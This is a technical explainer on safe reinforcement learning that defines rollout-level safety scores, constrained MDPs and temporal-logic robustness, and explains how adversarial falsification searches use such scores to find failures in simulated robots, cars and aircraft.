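# Defining a safety reward over whole rollouts in reinforcement learning and using it to search for failures

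## Background on rewards, safety costs and adversaries

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that grades the result, and over many attempts learns to act in ways that earn higher grades. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, which grades how safely the program behaved over a whole run. After training, a tester can give this second number to a search procedure that alters the traffic, the wind or the sensor readings around the program until the safety grade is bad. Engineers can then replay and study each failure. Most research on using safety grades for training and testing has been done in simulators, with robots, cars and aircraft.

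### Agents, rollouts and rewards

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes the interaction between them as a series of time steps. At step $t$, the agent observes the *state* $s_t$ and picks an *action* $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a *reward*. The agent picks actions according to its *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

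OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to get through a cluttered space. Its simplest robot, Point, has one actuator for turning and another for moving forwards or backwards. The state includes the positions of the robot, its goal and the clutter, and an action is a setting of the two actuators. The robot earns the task reward by reaching the goal. A *rollout*, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run. Many papers call it a "trajectory" or "episode".

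Underneath sits a model from probability theory, the Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, however the agent got there. The probability of a whole rollout is therefore a product, which Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write in essentially this form:

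$$p_\pi(\tau) = P_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $P_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. Training changes only the $\pi$ factors. The environment determines the other factors in the product, and an adversary acts by changing them.

The agent tries to maximise the total reward of a rollout, usually with *discounting*, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task has no fixed end. If every run stops after a limited number of steps, $\gamma$ can be 1, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses this value in its tests of aircraft software. The choice matters for safety because, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 300 weighs about a twentieth as much as one at the start, which few safety engineers would want.

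A single step's reward is also a poor guide to whether the action was good, since the consequences may come much later. Many algorithms therefore learn a *critic*, an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. A critic can also estimate future harm, and Roy and colleagues train a separate critic for each behaviour they want to limit. If a robot is rolling fast towards an obstacle, a good critic for harm gives a high estimate before any damage is done.

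### Keeping safety apart from the task reward

Subtracting points for accidents is the obvious way to make an agent careful, but it can fail if the penalty is too small relative to the reward. In OpenAI's example, a self-driving car earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the fare is high enough relative to the fine, the car earns more by driving recklessly.

Raising the penalty for unsafe behavior helps, but nobody can work out before training which penalty will give a desired level of safety, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too large a penalty may produce one that learns nothing. They add that a fixed penalty does nothing to limit accidents during training, even if the final agent is safe. This second objection has little force when all training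 happens in a simulator, as they more or less concede, but the first applies everywhere.

Roy and colleagues measured how hard it is to guess workable penalty weights. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With the marker requirement alone, every weight produced an agent that complied, and many of those agents also did the task well. With two requirements, only 2 of 49 training runs produced an agent that complied and did the task well. With three, none of 343 did. The grid was coarse and the experiment covered one task, so the exact counts mean little, but the region of workable weights clearly shrinks fast as requirements are added.

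Another objection to penalties is that they weaken accountability. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, observe that lowering a penalty weight relaxes a safety requirement while looking like routine tuning, whereas an outsider can check a stated limit. They apply this argument only to non-negotiable requirements, and think a penalty may well be better for mild preferences.

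The usual alternative is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the prevalent formalism of the field:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

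The designer chooses the policy $\pi$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}$ is the average over the rollouts that this policy produces, $T$ is the last step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r$ is the task reward. The new symbol $c$ is the *safety cost*, a non-negative number at each step that rises above zero when something unsafe happens. The other new symbol, $d$, is the *cost budget*, the most safety cost the policy may incur. If there are several hazards, each has its own cost and budget. In the car example, the designer now picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm finds the penalty that achieves it.

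The constraint in a CMDP applies to average cost, so the best policy sometimes has to choose at random, which is never necessary in a plain MDP. Suppose a delivery robot has a slow route with reward 1 and cost 0, and a fast route with reward 3 and cost 2, and the budget is 1. Always taking the fast route breaks the budget. The best policy chooses each route with probability 1/2, for an average reward of 2 and an average cost of exactly 1. No penalty weight on cost singles out this policy, because the fast route is best below a weight of 1, the slow route is best above it, and every mixture ties at exactly 1. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that for some constrained problems no weighted sum of rewards yields the policy the designer wants.

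If the coin toss looks like cheating, the designer can impose a stricter constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common forms of constraint. One of them requires a rollout to stay within budget with probability 1, which makes the robot take the slow route.

Critics say constraints only move the difficulty from the reward to the cost. Someone still has to write $c$, and an agent trained on a cost that omits a hazard has no reason to avoid that hazard. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards, and that a cost for striking a person stays relevant whatever job the robot has, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next. They offer the benefits of separating costs from rewards as a conjecture. It seems reasonable, but it doesn't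 answer the critics' main point, because the guarantee in the formula covers only the hazards in $c$.

### One score, two opposite uses

From here on, a safety cost belongs to a single step and is bad when high. A *safety score* belongs to a whole rollout and is good when high, and a score below zero means that the rollout broke the safety requirement. The simplest way to get from one to the other is to subtract the costs from the budget:

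$$S(\tau) = d - \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)$$

With this score, the CMDP constraint is equivalent to requiring that $S$ be at least zero on average. Other scores need no step-by-step costs, such as the closest distance between two aircraft minus the distance the rules require. In the testing literature, "cost" can have the opposite meaning. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use "cost function" for the quantity an adversary minimises, so their cost is low when things are dangerous and is a safety score in the convention above.

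Now let $x$ stand for the *disturbances* in a rollout, meaning anything the adversary may set: the starting state, sensor errors, gusts of wind, the movements of other drivers. Write $\tau(\pi, x)$ for the rollout that results when policy $\pi$ meets disturbances $x$, and $R$ for its discounted task reward. The designer and the adversary then face these two problems, where $\pi^*$ is the *tested agent*, already trained and now fixed (and, to keep the formula short, free of coin tosses):

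| | Designer, in training | Adversary, in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | $\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_x[R(\tau(\pi,x))]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}_x[S(\tau(\pi,x))] \ge 0$ | $\min_{x \in X} S(\tau(\pi^*,x))$ |
| May change | the policy $\pi$ | the disturbances $x$, within an allowed set $X$ |
| Has to leave alone | how often each disturbance occurs | the tested agent and the workings of the simulator |
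| Succeeds when | the average score is zero or more and task reward is high | a single rollout scores below zero |

The choice of the set $X$ needs thought, because an adversary allowed to swerve an oncoming car into the agent's lane at the last moment can always cause a crash.

Engineers use the term *falsification* for an adversary's score-guided search for inputs that make a system violate a requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a simulated car with an automatic transmission, whose speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the highest speed in that window. The adversary searches over ten numbers, made up of seven throttle values and three brake values spread over 50 seconds. With no braking, and full throttle at only the first three throttle points, the car peaks at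 119.6 within the window, for a score of about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, for a score of about −0.2, which violates the requirement. A pass-or-fail verdict would treat the first attempt the same as a parked car, but the score shows how close it came to failing, so the adversary can use it to guide the search.

The two problems differ in more than direction. The designer's constraint applies to an average over the disturbances that normally occur, while the adversary needs only one rollout. The coin-tossing robot has an average score of exactly zero and so satisfies its constraint, yet half its rollouts on average score −1. A tester who finds one of those rollouts has found a real breach of the per-rollout limit. But the training algorithm solved the problem it was given, so the fault, if there is one, is in the designer's choice to constrain an average.

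*Robust* reinforcement learning includes an adversary in training. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe a version in which the designer looks for the policy with the highest reward under the worst transition probabilities in some allowed set. One common method updates the agent and the adversary in turn. This adversary usually targets the task reward of an agent that is still changing, while the adversary in the table targets the safety score of a finished agent.

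### Where the two lines of work came from

The designer's problem grew out of operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces Markov decision processes (MDPs) to the late 1940s and 1950s, when researchers used them for problems such as managing inventory over time. *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* (1965) showed that linear programming could handle decision problems with many side constraints, which were difficult for dynamic programming, the usual method of working backwards step by step. Kallenberg (2012) lists additional constraints among the main elements of Derman's 1970 book on MDPs. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the constrained MDP (CMDP) to Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which is the standard theory, but the idea had appeared decades earlier.

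In *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, Altman applies this formalism to networks that carry voice, video and data together, each with its own bounds on delay and lost data. In 2019, Ray and colleagues used the formalism to limit collisions instead of lost data, and proposed it as the standard way to state safety requirements in reinforcement learning.

The adversary's problem comes from engineers who had to check control systems too complicated to prove correct. Formal verification can show that a system has no failures, but, as Lee and colleagues explain, it works poorly for large systems in messy surroundings. Falsification looks for a counterexample in simulation instead of a proof. Around 2010, researchers began to guide the search with *temporal-logic robustness*, the margin by which a run satisfies or breaks a requirement written in a formal language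 about time. The speed limit in the car example is a requirement of this kind. Tools such as S-TaLiRo and Breach use this margin to search for failures.

In an early case from aviation, Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They looked for the most likely sequence of events leading to a near mid-air collision, which Corso and colleagues define as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. They ran the search with reinforcement learning, so the adversary was a learning agent whose actions were disturbances, and they reported their findings to the development team. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), researchers have since applied the method to flight management systems,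 self-driving cars and large language models.

Safe reinforcement learning mostly adds up costs over a rollout, so many small lapses can outweigh one large one. Testers of control systems mostly score a rollout by its worst moment instead, as in the car example, where only the peak speed counts.

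## Score a single rollout for safety

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from every obstacle, and a simulator records its clearance, the distance to the nearest obstacle, at six steps. In rollout A, the clearances in metres are 2.0, 1.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.5, so the robot is slightly too close for three steps. In rollout B, they are 2.0, 2.0, 0.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.0, so the robot hits an obstacle once and otherwise stays well clear. The designer's choice of scoring method determines which rollout counts as less safe.

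### Counts, totals and margins

The *margin* $m_t$ is the clearance at step $t$ minus 0.5, so it is negative when the robot is too close. Over steps 0 to 5, the margins are 1.5, 1.0, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 1.0 in rollout A, and 1.5, 1.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 in rollout B. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[m_t<0]$ is 1 if the margin is negative and 0 otherwise. The discount factor in the table is 0.9.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | Worse |
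|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of unsafe steps | $\sum_t \mathbb{1}[m_t<0]$ | 3 | 1 | A |
| Discounted sum of costs | $\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[m_t<0]$ | 2.20 | 0.81 | A |
| Any violation | $\max_t \mathbb{1}[m_t<0]$ | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Total shortfall | $\sum_t \max(0,-m_t)$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | B |
| Worst margin | $\min_t m_t$ | −0.1 | −0.5 | B |

The worst margin is already a safety score, but the designer has to subtract each of the other four measures from a budget to get one. The size of the budget affects which rollouts pass. With a budget of two unsafe steps, rollout A scores 2 − 3 = −1 and fails, while rollout B scores 2 − 1 = 1 and passes, even though the robot hit something.

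Counts are easy to write and common in safe reinforcement learning. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated cars and drones on tasks that use them. In some of these tasks, a vehicle has to stay in a corridor and below a speed limit, and it incurs a cost of 1 at each step where it breaks either rule. The cost is capped at 1 per step, so a drone that is speeding outside the corridor scores the same as one that is only speeding. Someone who thinks the combination is especially dangerous would need a different cost.

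The discounted formula, which gives early violations more weight, also works with graded costs, such as the shortfall at each step, instead of ones and zeros.

The any-violation measure is never larger than the count. Some researchers therefore limit the average count when they want to limit the probability of any violation, which Wachi and colleagues describe as much harder to handle directly. This substitution is conservative, but it can be very strict on an agent whose rare failures last a long time.

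*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) also uses the worst margin. It defines the safety value of a trajectory as the lowest value that a constraint function reaches along it. If there are several requirements, it takes the smallest margin at each step. An adversary picks disturbances to lower this value while the agent acts to keep it high.

### What an adversary looks for under each score

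An adversary that maximises the count searches for long violations, however shallow. The count is highest when a robot follows a wall at 0.49 m for the entire run, and much lower for a head-on collision that lasts one step. Discounting still favours long violations but gives more weight to those near the start.

The any-violation measure scores all failures equally, so the search can stop at the first one it finds. Total shortfall combines the depth and duration of a violation at a fixed rate, so a long close pass can score worse than a collision. Six steps at a clearance of 0.4 m add up to 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the collision. An engineer who considers contact different in kind from a close pass should modify this score before using it.

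Scoring a rollout by its worst margin rewards the adversary only for the deepest single breach. One contact and six contacts both score −0.5. A gentle touch and a full-speed crash also score the same, because clearance cannot fall below zero. If impact speed matters, the designer has to include it in the margin.

These differences concern failed rollouts. A search usually starts without any, and until it finds one, only the worst margin can guide the adversary, as in the speed-limit example. Two safe rollouts whose closest approaches are 1.9 m and 0.6 m have worst margins of 1.4 and 0.1, but both score zero on the other four measures. Corso and colleagues report that the distance at closest approach is commonly used to test collision avoidance.

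Some testers prefer an average score once the agent fails. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) compares the two kinds of score on a car whose engine must stay at or below 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) and whose speed must stay at or below 100, both for 30 seconds. It first minimised the worst margin. The resulting run broke both limits, but the score depended only on one moment of excessive engine speed, so the speeding after 20 seconds did not affect it. Minimising an average over all the violating stretches produced a run with more severe violations, meaning a larger total excess over time. This is unsurprising, because the average-based score measures something close to that total. Still, an engineer looking for a sustained problem such as overheating would want to minimise the average.

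### Runs of different lengths

Any score that adds up costs depends on how long the run lasts. Suppose one agent violates a safety rule on all 10 steps before it crashes and the simulator stops. Another completes 100 steps and violates the rule on every fifth one. The first agent has 10 violations and the second has 20, so counting violations ranks the agent that crashed as safer.

The distortion is worst when the event that ends the run has no cost of its own. In Fan and colleagues' driving task, only exceeding 10 km/h incurs a cost. Collisions and leaving the road end the run, and the simulator records them separately. A car that rolls slowly off the road in its first few seconds therefore has a safety cost of zero.

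The same effect can make an adversary's stronger attack look less dangerous to someone who considers only total cost. Fan and colleagues fed a simulated drone false sensor readings with increasingly large errors. From the smallest errors to the largest, the average cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. But the total cost per run rose to 54.8 at a mid-sized error, then fell to 43.2 when the error doubled, because the drone no longer flew long enough to accumulate a higher total.

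To fix this, they report two more numbers beside the total: the violations per step and the share of runs that end early. In the example, the agent that crashed has a rate of 1.0 violations per step and the agent that finished has a rate of 0.2, so the rate correctly ranks the second agent as safer. The rate is not enough by itself, since the car that rolls off the road has a rate of zero. It is also unclear how to average rates over many runs. Fan and colleagues divide all the violations by all the steps, which gives long runs more weight. For these two agents, that gives 30/110, or about 0.27, whereas the plain average of their rates is 0.6.

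When an adversary needs a single number, the designer can count the steps missing from a run that ends early as violations. Fan and colleagues do this in a test on a physical robot, where each run should last 300 steps. If the robot leaves the track, they count every remaining step as a violation. By that rule, the agent that crashed after 10 of 100 steps scores 100, and the other agent still scores 20. The rule treats a crash as no worse than violating the limit for the rest of the run, which may be too lenient for some crashes, but it removes the reward for failing early.

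A worst-margin score doesn't grow with every extra lapse, but it still depends on run length, because each extra step can lower the minimum and never raise it. Comparisons between agents therefore need runs of the same planned length.

### Requirements about time

A safety requirement can be as simple as "never come closer than 0.5 m", but it can also set a deadline for an event or require one event to follow another. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements, and *robustness* extends the idea of a margin to any requirement written in it.

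The robustness of a basic condition on one step, such as a clearance of at least 0.5 m, is the margin $m_t$. A few rules extend robustness to larger requirements, given here in the discrete-time form that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use. We write $\rho(\varphi,t)$ for the robustness of requirement $\varphi$ judged from step $t$ onwards.

| Requirement | Robustness at step $t$ |
|---|---|
| not $\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi,t)$ |
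| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | $\min(\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t))$ |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | $\max(\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t))$ |
| always $\varphi$, from $a$ to $b$ steps ahead | $\min_{t+a\le t'\le t+b}\ \rho(\varphi,t')$ |
| eventually $\varphi$, from $a$ to $b$ steps ahead | $\max_{t+a\le t'\le t+b}\ \rho(\varphi,t')$ |

"And" takes the minimum because a pair of requirements is only as safe as the one closer to failing, and "always" is a long chain of "and". "Eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment is enough. For "always keep a clearance of at least 0.5 m", judged from step 0, the rules give

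$$\rho = \min_{0\le t\le 5}\ (\text{clearance}_t - 0.5) = \min_t m_t,$$

which is the worst margin: −0.1 for rollout A and −0.5 for rollout B.

The requirement could instead be that, at every step, the robot either has a clearance of at least 0.5 m or gets back to at least 1.0 m within two steps. In rollout A, the robot first comes too close at step 2, with a margin of −0.1. Its best clearance from step 2 to step 4 is 0.4 m, which misses the recovery target by 0.6. "Or" takes the larger of −0.1 and −0.6, and no other step has a lower value, so the rollout scores −0.1 and fails. In rollout B, the robot collides at step 2, with a margin of −0.5, but it reaches 2.0 m a step later and beats the recovery target by 1.0. Every other step scores 1.5, so the rollout passes with a robustness of 1.0. An adversary searching with this requirement would discard rollout B despite the collision. The score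 is calculated correctly, but the requirement needs another clause that forbids contact.

STL also has an "until" operator, for requirements such as "stay out of the loading zone until the gate is open". Each moment when the gate might count as open gets a value, which is the smaller of the gate's margin at that moment and the worst zone margin up to then. The requirement's robustness is the largest of these values. This calculation puts minima inside a maximum, which causes problems when engineers smooth the score.

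The name "robustness" refers to how much a signal can change before the verdict changes. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) illustrates this with two signals that must rise above 10 within two time units whenever they fall below −10. Both comply, but one does so by such a small margin that a little noise makes it fail. The paper formally defines robustness as this tolerance and proves that the min and max rules never overestimate it. So if a robot exceeds its required clearance by at least 0.3 m throughout a rollout, any rollout whose clearances differ by less than 0.3 m at every step also complies.

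The rules can understate the tolerance, however. "The clearance is at least 0.5 m or it is below 0.5 m" is always true, yet at a clearance of 0.7 m the rules give it a robustness of only 0.2. The guarantee also applies only to the recorded clearances, not to the disturbances that affect them. A small gust at the wrong moment may change the clearance by far more than 0.3 m.

The robot's clearance may also fall briefly below every recorded value between steps. Fainekos and Pappas account for this by bounding how far a signal can move between samples. If the clearance changes by at most 1 m per second and the simulator records it every 0.1 seconds, it can dip at most 0.05 m below the lower of two neighbouring values. If the worst recorded margin is at least 0.05 m, the true margin therefore never falls below zero during the run.

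*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) explains that the sign of the robustness shows whether a rollout satisfies the requirement, except that a rollout with a value of exactly zero may or may not satisfy it. The paper also mentions robustness in time, such as how long before a deadline the required event occurs. A robot that always recovers with a wide clearance, but only just before the deadline, has high robustness in space and little in time.

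### Giving the score to a step-by-step algorithm

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of step rewards, but the minimum margin over a run can't generally be written as a sum of rewards that each depend only on one step's margin. Suppose it could be for two-step runs in which each margin is 0 or 1. The runs (1, 1) and (0, 0) have minimums of 1 and 0, so their rewards would add up to 1. The runs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a minimum of 0, so their rewards would add up to 0. But both pairs of runs contain the same four step rewards, so the two sums would have to be equal. Therefore, no such rewards exist.

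The trouble is that what a step does to the minimum depends on what came before. In rollout A the first clearance of 0.4 m lowers the worst margin from 1.0 to −0.1, and the next two change nothing. An algorithm that knows the lowest margin so far can work this out at each step. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add the running minimum $h_t$ to the state and pay out only the changes in it:

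$$h_{t+1} = \min(h_t, m_t), \qquad r_t = \min(0,\ m_t - h_t),$$

with the first margin as both the first reward and the first running minimum. Rollout A then earns 1.5, −0.5, −1.1, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to −0.1. Rollout B earns 1.5, 0, −2.0, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to −0.5. Both totals are the worst margins. An adversary that is itself a reinforcement learner can use the same rewards with the signs reversed, and so gains something each time it brings the robot closer than before.

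Nägele and colleagues prove that, for any policy, the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected value of the original objective. Standard algorithms and their convergence proofs then apply unchanged. But this equality holds only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards for rollout A total about 0.16, which looks like a pass, so a discounted version needs adjusted rewards.

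The agent needs the extra state because the best action can depend on past rewards. In a small example from the paper, the objective is the smaller of two rewards, and a coin toss sets the first to 1 or −1. The agent then chooses between two actions, one of which is a gamble that gives 1 nine times in ten and −2 otherwise. After a 1, the gamble is the better choice and gives an average minimum of 0.7. After a −1, it cannot raise the minimum and may lower it, so the agent should choose the other action. Earlier methods left out the past reward and failed on this problem.

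In a larger test, a simulated spacecraft had to land in wind without going too fast at any point. Agents trained on the maximum speed consistently balanced landing well and staying slow better than agents penalised for the sum of squared speeds. The second group was optimising something else, so the result mainly confirms that it helps to train on the score one cares about.

For a budget on total cost, the useful thing to remember is how much of it is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add this quantity to the state as $z_t$, starting from the full budget $d$:

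$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma},$$

where $c_t$ is the safety cost at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for safety. The division by $\gamma$ keeps the update the same at every step. Without discounting and with a budget of two unsafe steps, rollout A starts with 2 and has 1, 0 and −1 left after its three violations, while rollout B ends with 1. Costs are never negative, so an overspent budget stays overspent. Sootla and colleagues give the agent a very large penalty whenever $z_t$ is below zero, with the aim of keeping every rollout within budget and not just the average one.

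An agent that knows its remaining budget can grow more careful as the budget shrinks. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes the remaining budget as measuring the distance to the unsafe region. Because the budget is the starting value of $z$, a policy trained with one budget can work with others. The drawback is that somebody has to choose a large number for the penalty, which in theory is infinite. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) keeps a similar record of past costs but replaces the penalty with the change in a smooth function of that record, which stays bounded.

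Other requirements need more memory. For the rule about recovering within two steps, the state must include both the lowest value so far and how long the robot has been too close. Storing the complete history always works, as Nägele and colleagues note, but then the state grows with every step and learning becomes slow.

### Flat regions, abrupt changes and mismatched units

Even the right score can be hard to minimise. The simplest obstacle is a flat region, where small changes in the disturbance don't change the score. Counts are flat over all safe rollouts, then jump by 1 when the clearance drops from 0.50 to 0.49 m. Robustness can also be flat if the requirement depends on a quantity that takes only a few values.

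*Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (Ernst and Fejlek, 2024) gives the example of a simulated car with four gears. The requirement forbids a sequence of events: a speed above 50 in the first ten seconds, first gear at some point in the next ten, and fourth gear in the ten after that. Slightly more throttle rarely changes the gear, so the robustness score is constant over large regions of the input space. CMA-ES, a widely used search method that tries inputs around its current best guess, almost always stopped at once because all the neighbouring inputs had the same score.

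Minimum and maximum operations add abrupt changes of slope. The worst margin depends on a single step, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call the critical time, and a small change in the disturbance can move the critical time elsewhere in the run. Ties are a further problem for an algorithm that adjusts one step at a time. In rollout A, it would find no improvement, because raising one of the three clearances of 0.4 m leaves the other two unchanged and the worst margin at −0.1.

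Mismatched units cause the most trouble in practice, I'd guess from how often testers complain of them, and they are easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues discuss a car that must be going faster than 20 whenever its engine is above 4,000 rpm. The robustness is

$$\min_t\ \max(4000 - \text{rpm}_t,\ \text{speed}_t - 20).$$

At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 25, the margins are 1,000 for the engine and 5 for speed, so the maximum is 1,000. If the speed falls to 10, the maximum is still 1,000, which gives the adversary no information about speed. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would raise its margin from 1,000 to 60,000 without changing anything about the car.

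Differences in scale can also make a safe rollout look dangerous. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) considers a requirement that a car stay below a speed of 50 for ten seconds or exceed 2,700 rpm within thirty seconds. In its worked example, the car never goes faster than 5 or above 1,000 rpm. The margins are 45 and −1,700, and the robustness is the larger of the two, 45. The speed margin can only range from −70 to 50, so 45 is almost as safe as possible, even though it looks close to failure on a scale of thousands.

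Adding a clause to a requirement can prevent a search from finding a failure. Ernst and Fejlek ran CMA-ES from 50 random starting points on a requirement about engine speed, and 12 of the runs found a violation within 2,500 simulations. They then used "and" to add a clause about the car's speed. Any input that violated the original requirement also violated the combined one, but none of the 50 runs found such an input.

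The usual fix is to divide each margin by the range of its variable, but Corso and colleagues point out that testers may not know the range in advance. Rescaling is also a judgement about safety, since it sets how many metres of clearance count as much as one unit of speed. Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the margins. Their method repeatedly chooses one part of the requirement to try to violate, based on which parts have been yielding progress.

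### Smoothed robustness and its price

If the simulator lets an algorithm compute gradients, the designer can replace each minimum and maximum with a smooth approximation. A common choice is the log-sum-exp formula, which *STLCG++* (2025) gives for the maximum and, by reversing the signs, for the minimum:

$$\widetilde{\min}(m) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \sum_t e^{-\beta m_t}.$$

A larger $\beta$ brings the result closer to the true minimum. Deep learning practitioners commonly start with a small value and raise it during training.

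With $\beta = 10$, rollout A scores −0.21 and rollout B scores −0.50. Each of A's three unsafe steps now gets about a third of the gradient, which removes the problem with ties. But smoothing makes the worst margin less accurate. With $\beta = 2$, the scores are −0.69 and −0.54, so A ranks as less safe than B. Safe rollouts can also get negative scores. Six steps at a clearance of 0.6 m have a true worst margin of 0.1 but a smoothed one of −0.08 at $\beta = 10$.

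Smoothing can only lower the minimum and raise the maximum, and a raised maximum can make a failure look like a pass. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated wheeled robot that must stay out of a red zone until it reaches a green one. A path that cut 0.015 m into the red zone had a log-sum-exp score of +0.024. When an algorithm had to plan a path with a score of at least zero, its path went 0.058 m into the red zone.

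Subtracting the largest possible error from the smoothed maximum makes the score *sound*, meaning it is never positive on a violating run. Negating an underestimate produces an overestimate, which could break this guarantee, so *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) moves every "not" down to the basic conditions before any smoothing.

Even if the score is sound, log-sum-exp gives every step some share of the gradient, including the many steps at which nothing is wrong. This problem grows with the length of the run. In a test by Damera and colleagues, a robot arm reached into a forbidden zone for about a third of a second and then waited nearby. As the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the violating steps' share of the gradient fell from 0.22 to 0.04. Damera and colleagues' own smoothing method, based on an operation called sparsemax, gives zero weight to steps that are far enough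 from the worst one. With this method, the share stayed at 1 in the same test.

Sparsemax also has drawbacks. It understated the arm's true margin by 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the sound log-sum-exp score, so a planner using sparsemax may reject acceptable paths. When sparsemax gives a step zero weight, the algorithm also gets no signal that the step is about to become critical.

For a planner, the dangerous mistake is giving a positive score to a path that violates the safety requirement. An adversary is more concerned with false alarms, which occur because a sound score can be negative on a safe rollout. Exact robustness takes almost no computation once the simulation is finished, so an adversary can follow the smoothed score during the search and use the exact one to decide whether it has found a failure.

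## Turn the score into a constraint or a penalty

The same policy can produce very different rollouts because starting states vary, the environment is partly random, and the agent may choose actions at random. A robot can finish one rollout cleanly and hit a wall in the next. Each rollout gets its own safety score, so before training on these scores, the designer has to decide what must hold across all rollouts, such as a low average cost or a small share of rollouts with any violation.

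### Seven constraints on a policy

The survey by Wachi and colleagues compares seven constraints. In the table, $c_t$ is the safety cost at step $t$, $U$ is the set of unsafe states, $d$ is the cost budget, $d_t$ is a limit for step $t$ alone, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of a violation.

| What the designer limits | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average total cost | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big] \le d$ |
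| Average time in unsafe states | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}[s_t \in U]\big] \le d$ |
| Probability of any violation | $P(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t) \le \delta$ |
| Average cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le d_t$ for every $t$ |
| Total cost, with certainty | $P\big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d\big) = 1$ |
| Cost at each step, with certainty | $P(c_t \le d) = 1$ for every $t$ |
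| The same, with a limit that changes over time | $P(c_t \le d_t) = 1$ for every $t$ |

About half of the algorithms listed in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) limit the average total cost, as a standard CMDP does. This constraint is popular because a cost that adds up over a rollout has the same form as a reward, so reward minus weighted cost is another reward that any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise. The review also lists a constraint that keeps the total cost within a limit with at least some chosen probability, so a few rollouts may exceed the limit.

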